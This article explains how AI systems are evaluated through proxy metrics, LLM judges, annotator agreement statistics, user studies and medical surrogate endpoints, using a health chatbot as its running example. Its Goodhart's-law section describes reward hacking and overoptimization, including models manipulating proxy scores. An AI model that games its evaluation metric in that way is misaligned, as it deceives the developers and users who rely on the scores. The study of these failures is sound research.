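# User studies, proxy metrics and annotator checks in the evaluation of AI systems

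## Proxy metrics, annotator judgements and user studies

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it does what people want. This is often hard to measure directly, so evaluators mostly use scores that are easier to obtain, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, the word overlap between a machine's summary and a human one, or a grade from another model. Researchers disagree about how far such scores can replace studies with people.

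*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consults an AI chatbot for health information at least once a month. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer health questions, using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to produce text. The company can test the model on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and count the right answers. It can pay doctors or lay people to rate the chatbot's replies. Or it can give the chatbot to people with a real or acted medical problem and record whether they decide to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this last kind with 1,298 people.

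These results can easily differ. The model may correctly answer an exam question about a sudden, very severe headache as a sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor may give top marks to its reply to a full description of the case. But a frightened user who types only that their head hurts may never see that reply, or may see bleeding listed among several possible causes and pick a different one.

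The *target quality* is the property an evaluator wants to measure, such as medical knowledge, clarity or better decisions by users. A *proxy metric* is a score that a program computes without new human input and that evaluators use in place of the target quality. Whether a number counts as a proxy depends on the target. For example, a MedQA score is a fairly direct measure of exam knowledge but a much less direct measure of whether patients go to the right place for care. Grades from an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates outputs in place of a human annotator, are also proxies, even when they read like a person's opinion.

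An *annotator judgement* is a person's rating, label or choice about an item, made without using the system for a task of their own. In a *user study*, people use the system for a task, and researchers measure their behaviour, results or experience. A *user outcome* is what a person achieves or decides with the system, not how they rate it. For example, a person with a brain haemorrhage might give a chatbot a good rating but stay at home after using it and have a terrible outcome. Whether a proxy tracks what annotators judge to be good is therefore a separate question from whether it predicts what happens when people use the system.

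### Three levels of evaluation

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms a person can understand. Evaluation is especially difficult in this field because there is no set of correct explanations to check against. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed an influential ordering of evaluation methods, with three levels based on who takes part and what they do.

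*Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task. For a diagnostic tool, researchers measure how well doctors diagnose with it. For a tool that gives homework hints, they measure how students score on a later test. Researchers may shorten or simplify the task to get enough experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask them to include an important baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped.

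*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. They are usually lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or they might see an explanation and an input and be asked to predict the model's output or work out what change to the input would change it.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. It uses a formal definition as a proxy for the quality being evaluated. One such proxy is the number of features a model uses, on the assumption that people find a model with fewer features easier to understand.

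In the chatbot example, MedQA belongs to the level that involves no people, and annotators' ratings to the level of simplified tasks. The trial by Bean and colleagues comes close to real use, though its participants were not ill and acted out written scenarios.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that the human-grounded level mixes two kinds of measurement. Asking people to choose the better explanation measures their opinion, while asking them to predict the model's output measures their performance, because a prediction can be wrong. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies, which measured trust, understanding, usability, or how well people and AI performed together. In these studies, explanations made people feel that they understood the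 model better, but had mixed effects on objective tests of understanding.

Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, applied the taxonomy to language models and noted that it contains two substitutions. An evaluator can replace the real task with a *proxy task*, and can replace what people need from the system with a *proxy metric*. MedQA does both, using multiple-choice questions in place of requests for medical advice and the percentage answered correctly in place of the quality of that advice. Having annotators rate replies adds human judgement but still leaves out the real task, because the annotators have no symptoms and no decision to make. Liao and Xiao therefore place human ratings, like automatic metrics, further from real use than laboratory studies with users.

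Doshi-Velez and Kim still accept computed proxies, and consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the measure. For example, if earlier participants could follow small decision trees, a researcher who invents a more accurate small decision tree can report its accuracy without running a new user study. They also allow proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that the claim should match the evaluation, so a claim that a method helps in a particular application needs a test in that application, or at least a human experiment on a closely related task.

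The condition is hard to meet because someone has to find out which proxies work for which uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance on the real task in each cell. Researchers could use it to learn what the successful methods have in common, but every cell would need its own evaluation in a real application. In practice, evaluation fell far short of this. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and found that about one in five evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal examples.

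### Correlation and agreement

*Meta-evaluation* means checking a metric against human judgements. In the simplest case, the researcher measures how well the proxy's scores match annotators' ratings of the same items.

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely pairs of numbers fall on a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Rank correlations, usually Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ, depend only on the order. Suppose annotators rate five chatbot replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a proxy gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson's *r* is only about 0.72 because of the one extreme score. A company can use that proxy to pick the best reply, but not to measure how much better it is than the others.

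Neither kind of correlation requires the scores to be equal. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that two raters can correlate perfectly while one scores systematically higher than the other. An LLM judge that gives every reply one point more than the doctors do has a correlation of 1 with them, but will still pass replies that the doctors would have failed.

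For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the obvious measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is common. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that would arise by chance if each rater handed out labels at their usual rates but without looking at the items:

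κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, a doctor and an LLM judge each label 100 chatbot replies.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Doctor: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

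The judge and the doctor agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 replies, so P_o is 0.90. Each labels 90% of replies safe, so by chance both would label a reply "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes P_e 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If a program that prints "safe" every time replaced the judge, raw agreement with the doctor would still be 90%, but chance agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would be zero.

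In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models given identical prompts labelled the same answers on several treatment categories. Their κ values averaged 0.118 and never reached 0.5. In one category, the models agreed on a high percentage of answers, but κ was still low because the labels were so unevenly distributed.

James notes that when labels are lopsided, kappa can be low even if raters agree on nearly everything, and that statisticians have proposed more stable alternatives such as Gwet's AC1. Papers often attach verbal grades to kappa, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, but this convention is not universally accepted. For a safety question, it is probably best to look at the table itself, because no single coefficient clearly shows that the judge above missed five of the ten replies the doctor called unsafe.

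### The human ceiling

Whether a κ of 0.71 between an LLM judge and human annotators is good depends on how well the annotators agree with one another, which researchers call the *human ceiling*. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, reports both figures. Six annotators each labelled 30 responses, the same 30 as one other annotator, and an LLM judge labelled all 90. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76), so on that rubric the judge matched human labels about as often as a second annotator did.

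*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two LLM judges on 300 responses and collected ratings from nine annotators, whose ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. When annotators agree this closely, their own inconsistency is unlikely to be the main reason a judge departs substantially from them.

The word "ceiling" is misleading, though, because a proxy can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If two annotators each give the correct yes-or-no label 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree 68% of the time (both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4%). A proxy that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time, because only the annotator's mistakes cause disagreement.

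Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, demonstrated this by simulation. They had two noisy artificial annotators label data, trained a simple statistical model on the labels, and repeated this 100 times. The model's κ with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' κ with each other was only 0.16. This advantage depends on the model having the right information. In further runs, they hid a variable that the annotators used, and when that variable mattered enough, the model's κ fell below the annotators'.

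A low ceiling also makes it hard to tell good raters from bad ones. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that when certainty about the labels falls to 0.6, any rater, human or machine, can expect about 60% accuracy and has almost no chance of scoring above 80% on 100 items or more. In its experiments, models that were quite weak compared with humans on clear cases outperformed them on uncertain ones. Matching human agreement on a task with uncertain labels is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is good.

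All these statistics measure only whether a proxy tracks annotator judgement. If every doctor on the panel prefers thorough replies, but thorough replies confuse patients, then a judge can agree with the panel perfectly (κ = 1) and still lead the company to build a worse chatbot.

### Three versions of the claim

"Proxy metrics cannot replace studies with people" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

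The weakest version of the claim is that a proxy cannot validate itself. If the company runs MedQA a thousand more times, it gets a more precise MedQA score but learns nothing about whether the score means anything for patients. A second proxy helps only if someone has already checked that proxy against results from people. This version is close to a point of logic and hardly needs an experiment. Finding out how often and how badly particular proxies go wrong does require data, which come from studies where a metric and people score the same outputs. If annotators can see the target quality in the text, they may be all the company needs, and they can check the proxy cheaply by judging samples from parts of the dataset that it scores differently.

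A stronger claim is that some failures appear only when people use the system. One well-run experiment is enough to show that such failures exist, and the trial by Bean and colleagues may be one, since people with a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone. But a single experiment doesn't show how common these failures are or whether they persist with better models. Even high agreement between a metric and annotators is not evidence against such failures, because the annotators never had to decide what to type or which suggestion to believe.

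The strongest version is that no proxy can ever stand in for people. One proxy that reliably predicted user outcomes in some limited setting would refute this, so no number of failed proxies can prove it. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't hold this view, since they accept proxies for model classes that people have already tested. Some researchers go further and argue that people are worse than proxies at measuring certain qualities. Nauta and colleagues collect their reasons: participants favour simple explanations that fit their expectations over ones that reflect what the model does, a heatmap can look convincing while doing little more than tracing the edges in a picture, and results from user studies are hard to replicate or compare.

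Those objections are good ones when the target is faithfulness to the model, which participants cannot see. They apply only in part to the health chatbot. An answer key may check whether a recommended dose is correct better than a panel of patients would, since correctness does not depend on the patient's opinion. But whether patients understand the recommendation and follow it depends on what they do, so a proxy for that would have to predict behaviour, including for chatbots and users other than those it was first tested on.

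## Why a metric that correlates with quality can still give the wrong answer

Suppose the company behind the health chatbot runs a meta-evaluation and finds that its LLM judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with doctors' ratings of the same replies. To use the judge to choose between versions of the chatbot, the company needs to know whether the scores show that a change made the chatbot better. The correlation only describes how scores and ratings vary together across one set of replies. A little algebra shows that a judge with this correlation can still give the worse version a higher score.

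### Bias does not average out

Suppose doctors would on average rate chatbots A and B the same, but the judge gives B 0.2 points more because B writes longer replies. The company puts the same questions to both chatbots and averages the difference in the judge's scores. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 point from question to question, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.4. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.01 and the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.22, so the company wrongly becomes almost certain that B is better.

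For a bias b, a standard deviation σ and n questions, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

√(b² + σ²/n)

More scores shrink σ²/n but don't change b², so the typical error never falls below 0.2. If doctors' ratings are unbiased and vary as much as the judge's scores, the company can get a typical error of 0.2 from doctors' ratings on 25 questions, since 1/√25 = 0.2. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) make this point about machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. They use the metric to get more from a small set of human judgements rather than to replace it.

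A metric's bias distorts a comparison between two chatbots only if it differs between them, because an equal bias cancels when the company subtracts one average score from the other. Nobody can detect a difference in bias from one chatbot's replies alone.

### A higher score can go with lower quality

To see where such a bias could come from, let a proxy score P be the sum of a reply's quality Q and its length L:

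P = Q + L

If Q and L vary independently across replies, each with a variance of 1, then P has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Q, so its correlation with quality is r = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Now the company builds a new version whose replies are on average longer by 1 and worse by 0.5, so the average proxy score rises by 0.5. Given enough replies, a comparison by proxy will pick the worse version. A researcher would hardly notice the problem from the correlation. Within each version it is still 0.71, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. If the researcher pools equal numbers of replies from both versions, it falls only to 0.63.

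Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that even if a proxy correlates perfectly with the true outcome within each group of a medical trial, it may not show which group has the better outcome, because the line relating the two may have a different slope in each group. Suppose the old chatbot's quality always equals its score, and the new chatbot's quality is always half its score. If the average score rises from 4 with the old chatbot to 6 with the new one, average quality falls from 4 to 3, although r = 1 for each chatbot.

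### Picking the top scorers

Companies also use proxies to select, for example by training fifty versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Measure both quality and score in standard deviations from their averages. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the expected quality at a score of z is

E[quality | score = z] = r × z

In the example with length, replies that score 2 standard deviations above average are only 1.41 standard deviations above average in quality, because half of their extra points come from length. The highest-scoring of fifty versions will typically score about 2.25 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.5 across versions, the expected quality of that version is about 1.1 standard deviations above average, so the company gets half the improvement it would expect from the score.

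The top scorer tends to be worse than its score suggests, but it is still better on average than a version picked at random, and choosing from a hundred versions is still better than choosing from fifty. An evaluator who knows the correlation r can discount the expected gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and treats this as the easiest kind of selection error to overcome. However, the formula for the discount depends on the correlation holding as well among the highest scores as it does elsewhere.

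### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the idea that selection can ruin a measure, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name comes from a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

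A metric that correlates well with quality can still fail badly when it is used to select replies. Suppose the judge scores quality exactly right, except that it adds 10 points to one reply in a thousand. The correlation between score and quality is 0.95. The company generates many replies to each question and shows the user the highest-scoring one. The table gives averages for that reply, in standard deviations of quality above the mean.

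| Replies to choose from | Score of chosen reply | Quality of chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

If a metric mistakenly gives a top score to one reply in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that a set of 1,000 replies contains at least one such error. Choosing the highest-scoring reply then selects the faulty one, however bad it is. As the set grows, the quality of the chosen reply therefore rises at first and then falls, while its score keeps rising. A doctor who checks 100 random replies has about a 90% chance of seeing no faulty scores.

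How much harm a metric does depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure is the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the harm is very small. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are *negatively* correlated among the top scorers. A correlation computed on ordinary replies is little evidence of how often very large errors occur.

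A proxy can also fail through mechanisms other than large random errors. *Embedded Agency* follows a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) that includes *extremal* cases, where strong selection leads to unusual items for which the old relationship no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as its example of a *causal* failure. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. In *adversarial* failures, a model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak for that and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

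These authors studied *reward models*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies and then use as a proxy when training a chatbot. In their experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They tracked its scores as optimisation moved the chatbot further from its starting point, measuring that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to √K and then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that train without a separate reward model and methods that only pick the best of several replies. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues found the effect across a wide range of tasks in which a program learns from rewards.

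More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter gold model choose between replies up to 300,000 times, trained much smaller reward models on those choices, and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. For a simplified setting, they also proved that the gain in true quality is at most

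σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much larger than log(pM), the data cannot support the extra optimisation. To raise K by one unit and stay within this limit, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

In the experiments, the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

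The gold standard in this study was itself a model, so the experiments show how one proxy fails to track another. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. If anything, this setting should be easier for proxies than real use, because the gold model gives consistent answers and its preferences never depend on what a user does next. The problem also matters for evaluators who never train on their metric, because developers who see the results will keep the changes that score well. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores for AI explanations lose meaning in this way.

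### Two good correlations in a row

The company has checked the judge only against doctors' ratings, which isn't enough if it cares about what patients do. Suppose the judge's score correlates with the ratings at r, and the ratings correlate with patients' outcomes at s. Even if r and s are both positive, the score may not correlate with outcomes.

The post *When is correlation transitive* works out what actually follows. Scale the score, the ratings H and the outcome so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then split the score and the outcome into a part that the ratings predict and a remainder:

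score = r × H + √(1 − r²) × e₁

outcome = s × H + √(1 − s²) × e₂

The remainders e₁ and e₂ have variance 1 and no correlation with the ratings. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives

correlation of score and outcome = rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) × c

where c is the correlation between the remainders. Since c can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation lies between rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)), and both ends are possible.

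| Score and ratings (r) | Ratings and outcomes (s) | Lowest possible | If c = 0 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Two correlations of 0.7 therefore don't guarantee even a positive correlation between score and outcome. If the two correlations, r and s, are both positive, the guarantee requires r² + s² > 1, so if they are equal, each must be more than about 0.71.

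The remainder e₁ is whatever the judge's score reflects that doctors' ratings don't, and e₂ is whatever affects patients that doctors' ratings don't capture. The unknown c is negative if, for example, the judge gives extra credit for long lists of possible causes and such lists confuse patients. It is positive if the judge gives credit for plain wording that patients need but doctors overlook, and the judge may then predict outcomes better than rs suggests.

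The post also proves that if the remainders point in random directions, the average correlation is rs, so the company can reasonably hope for about 0.49 rather than the worst case. It can do better if it knows why the ratings and outcomes are correlated. But both correlations have to hold for the same kind of replies and patients, and even a strong correlation between score and outcome does not rule out the reversal described above when the company changes the chatbot.

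### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. To find out whether a drug prevents deaths, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years, so they often use a *surrogate endpoint* instead. This is a measure, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that responds sooner and stands in for the outcome patients care about.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), patients died more often on drugs that suppressed a risk factor for sudden death than on a placebo. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, so it seemed plausible that suppressing those beats would save lives. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes first treating 2,309 patients and finding a drug that worked for 1,727 of them (75%), meaning that it suppressed their extra beats. The investigators then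 randomly assigned those patients to their drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial.

CAST admitted only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the beats, which were the surrogate, so an initial failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that the manufacturers' data on more than 3,000 patients had given no indication of this serious harm. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports that this stage also ended early, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two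 weeks of treatment.

Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a situation where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The length example has the same structure.

The same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a criterion for when a surrogate is good enough. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In practice this mainly requires that the surrogate predicts the true endpoint and that, once the surrogate's history is known, the treatment makes no further difference to the risk:

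risk(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = risk(outcome | surrogate)

For chatbots, this means that two conversations with the same score should lead to equally good outcomes on average, whichever chatbot produced them. The metric in the length example fails this criterion because the new version's replies are worse on average at any given score. At a score of P, their expected quality is P/2 − 0.75, compared with P/2 for the old version's replies. The heart drugs presumably failed the criterion too, by raising deaths through some route other than the extra heartbeats.

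Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet this standard. Later researchers turned to a more practical test that compares effects across many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *individual-level* surrogacy, where patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome, from *trial-level* surrogacy, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more.

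Evidence that a metric predicts patients' outcomes doesn't show that a treatment's effect on the metric predicts its effect on those outcomes. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those with no detectable tumour left after drug treatment before surgery had less than half the rate of later relapse, other serious cancer events or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the share of patients without a detectable tumour explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03, with a confidence interval up to 0.25).

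One likely reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures regardless of treatment. Similarly, easy medical questions may lead to high judge scores and good patient decisions whichever chatbot answers them. Scores and decisions would then correlate across conversations, but that correlation wouldn't show which chatbot is better. Most of the agreement statistics in the previous section are of this individual-level kind.

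### The argument step by step

The case against relying on a correlation can now be stated as a chain of premises.

1. The evaluator wants to know whether a new system is better than an old one on the target quality.
2. The proxy score depends partly on things other than that quality, such as length.
3. A new system can change those other things while leaving quality the same or making it worse.
4. A correlation among replies from existing systems puts no limit on how much a new system will change them.
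5. Therefore a higher score, together with a good correlation, does not establish that the new system is better.

If developers select or train on the score, they will tend to find the kind of changes premise 3 describes, which makes an error more likely. If the target is a user outcome and the company validated its metric against ratings, premise 2 also covers everything that makes ratings differ from outcomes.

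Premise 4 is algebra and seems secure. Premise 2 is weakest for metrics that nearly measure the target itself, such as checking arithmetic answers against a key. The main dispute is about premise 3. The argument shows that a new system can break the link between score and quality, but not how often this happens. If most changes that raise the score also raise quality, a proxy will usually give the right answer, and a company that insists on a user study for every small change will waste a lot of money. Measuring how often the link breaks requires scores and human results for many pairs of systems.

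Researchers can also reject a good proxy too quickly. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulates cancer screening trials in which the surrogate is valid. Of these trials, 76% detected an effect on the surrogate but only 37% detected an effect on deaths, because deaths are rarer. A single trial that finds a significant effect on the surrogate but no significant effect on deaths therefore doesn't prove the surrogate invalid. Similarly, a small user study that finds no clear benefit from a higher-scoring chatbot may have had too few users to detect one. CAST is much stronger evidence against its surrogate because it found a clear effect in the opposite direction.

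### Can a validated metric be reused?

One could object that the company needs people only once, to show that the metric works, and can then use the metric on every later version. Some evidence from medicine supports this. Buyse and colleagues analyzed 8 trials, with 21,480 patients in total, of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer. The drugs' effects on survival without a recurrence explained about 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. Measuring survival without a recurrence could roughly halve the wait for results, since it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

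This validation compared treatment effects. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a set of system pairs for which the company knows both the change in score and the change in patient outcomes. A thousand rated replies from one chatbot couldn't replace those pairs, however well the ratings matched the scores. Even the 85% figure has a confidence interval from 67% to 100%, so a prediction for the next system would still be uncertain.

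The new system must also resemble the ones already tested. Prentice thought that blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Baker and Kramer describe a case where applying a surrogate to a different kind of treatment would have been dangerous. Statins and combined hormone replacement therapy both lower cholesterol, but statins reduce heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, while the hormone therapy increases them. Similarly, a judge that has correctly ranked several chatbots differing only in their medical knowledge may be reliable for the next update of that kind. The company has much less reason to trust it with a chatbot that starts asking patients questions before giving advice, because this changes how patients reach a decision.

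A proxy metric can also become less valid when conditions change. Across 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to new treatments that patients could receive after their disease had progressed, which reduced the first treatment's influence on how long they lived. A chatbot metric could become less valid in a similar way if patients start showing the replies to a pharmacist or learn to ignore a warning that appears in every reply.

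Reusing a validated metric is safest when nobody has optimised against it since the validation. If the company has trained the chatbot on the judge's scores, the new replies may be the kind that the judge scores wrongly, even if the chatbot looks much like its predecessors. The company then needs new human results from the trained version. The metric also doesn't measure harms it was never meant to capture, such as patients no longer seeing their doctor.

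These limits apply to bad results as well as good ones. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors overgeneralised from CAST, whose patients had survived a heart attack and mostly had not had their blocked arteries reopened. Guidelines later warned against flecainide and related drugs in many forms of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

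## Studies that score the same outputs by metric and by people

A metric can correlate well with quality and still pick the worse system. Researchers can't work out from algebra how well real metrics perform, so they run meta-evaluations, in which a metric and a group of people score the same outputs.

### How a meta-evaluation works

Suppose the company with the health chatbot wants to know whether its LLM judge can recognise safe advice. A meta-evaluation would go like this:

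1. Several chatbots answer the same set of patients' questions.
2. The company decides exactly what raters should judge, for example whether a patient who follows the advice would be safe.
3. Several doctors rate each reply without seeing the judge's score or the name of the chatbot.
4. The judge scores the same replies.
5. The company calculates how well the scores match the ratings, and compares this with how well the doctors match one another.

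The result is evidence of how far the judge agrees with doctors on questions and replies like those in the sample. If the company later adds questions about medicines for children, it will need new ratings. Like any measure of agreement, the result doesn't show how the replies affect patients.

A low correlation may be the fault of the ratings and not the metric. If the raters' errors are random,

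observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, and not from which doctors happened to rate them. At a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. The company can raise the reliability by averaging more doctors' ratings of each reply.

For yes-or-no labels, the company should report both the share of matching labels and a correlation, because the same match rate can occur with very different correlations. If the doctors and the judge each flag 50 of 1,000 replies as unsafe, with 35 flagged by both, their labels match on 97% of replies but the correlation is only 0.68. If each flagged half of the replies and their labels still matched on 97%, the correlation would be 0.94.

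### Items and systems

The company can calculate the correlation at two levels. An *item-level* correlation compares scores and ratings reply by reply, and shows whether the judge can tell better replies from worse ones. For a *system-level* correlation, the company first averages the scores and ratings over all of a chatbot's replies, and then checks whether the judge can tell better chatbots from worse ones. These can be very different. To see why, split each rating and score into parts:

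rating = a + q

score = a + q + b + e

Here a is the chatbot's average quality, and q is how much better or worse this reply is than that average. The judge adds a bias b for or against the chatbot and a random error e on each reply. Averaging over many replies shrinks the effect of e but not of b.

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 for a across chatbots, 1 for q and 2 for e, and the judge has no bias. The judge is then poor at ranking one chatbot's replies, but its errors mostly cancel in averages over 100 replies. Now suppose the judge is biased but makes no random errors. Three chatbots have average ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4, and the judge adds 2, 1 and 0 points to them, so their average scores are 5, 4.5 and 4. The judge ranks each chatbot's replies perfectly but reverses the order of the chatbots.

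| Judge | Correlation among one chatbot's replies | Correlation among chatbots' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Large random errors, no bias | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| No random errors, biased towards worse chatbots | 1 | −1 |

The level that matters depends on the use. A company that generates ten replies and shows the user the best one needs a judge that is reliable at the item level. To choose between two chatbots, it needs a judge that is reliable at the system level, which a high item-level correlation does not guarantee.

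System-level correlations have a practical weakness, which is that researchers rarely have many systems. Studies often report Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of systems and checks whether the metric and the people put them in the same order. With no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

so a τ of 0.5 means that the metric and the people agree on the order of 75% of pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs, but these overlap heavily. A metric that had nothing to do with quality would still get a τ above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty.

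### Metrics for interpretability

Some of the earliest evidence that metrics and people can disagree came from topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of documents into themes. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead showed people some of a topic's most probable words, mixed in one that didn't belong, and asked them to find it. The odd word is easy to find if the topic makes sense, like "tax" in a list of animals. Some models that predicted documents better had topics that made less sense to people.

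Interpretability researchers often assume that people find smaller models easier to understand, but size can be measured in several ways. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) found that the choice of measure changes which model counts as smallest. Its main test used decision trees, which are flowcharts that reach a prediction through a series of questions about a case. The four proxies for interpretability were the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it uses, the average length of the path to a prediction, and the average number of different features on that path.

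Lage and colleagues collected many trees that were accurate enough, then timed people as they worked out what a tree would predict for a given case. After each round, a statistical model chose the next tree to test, to find ones that people could follow quickly. The model was not given the four proxies. After ten rounds on data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, the search settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, it settled on trees with the fewest features.

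This is fairly encouraging for proxies, since in both cases a simple count would have led to much the same trees. But it was a different count each time, and finding out which one required testing with people. The evidence is also limited, because the participants were a small group of machine learning researchers and speed is only one part of understanding. In pilot studies with crowdworkers, response times varied so much between people that the method wasn't worthwhile.

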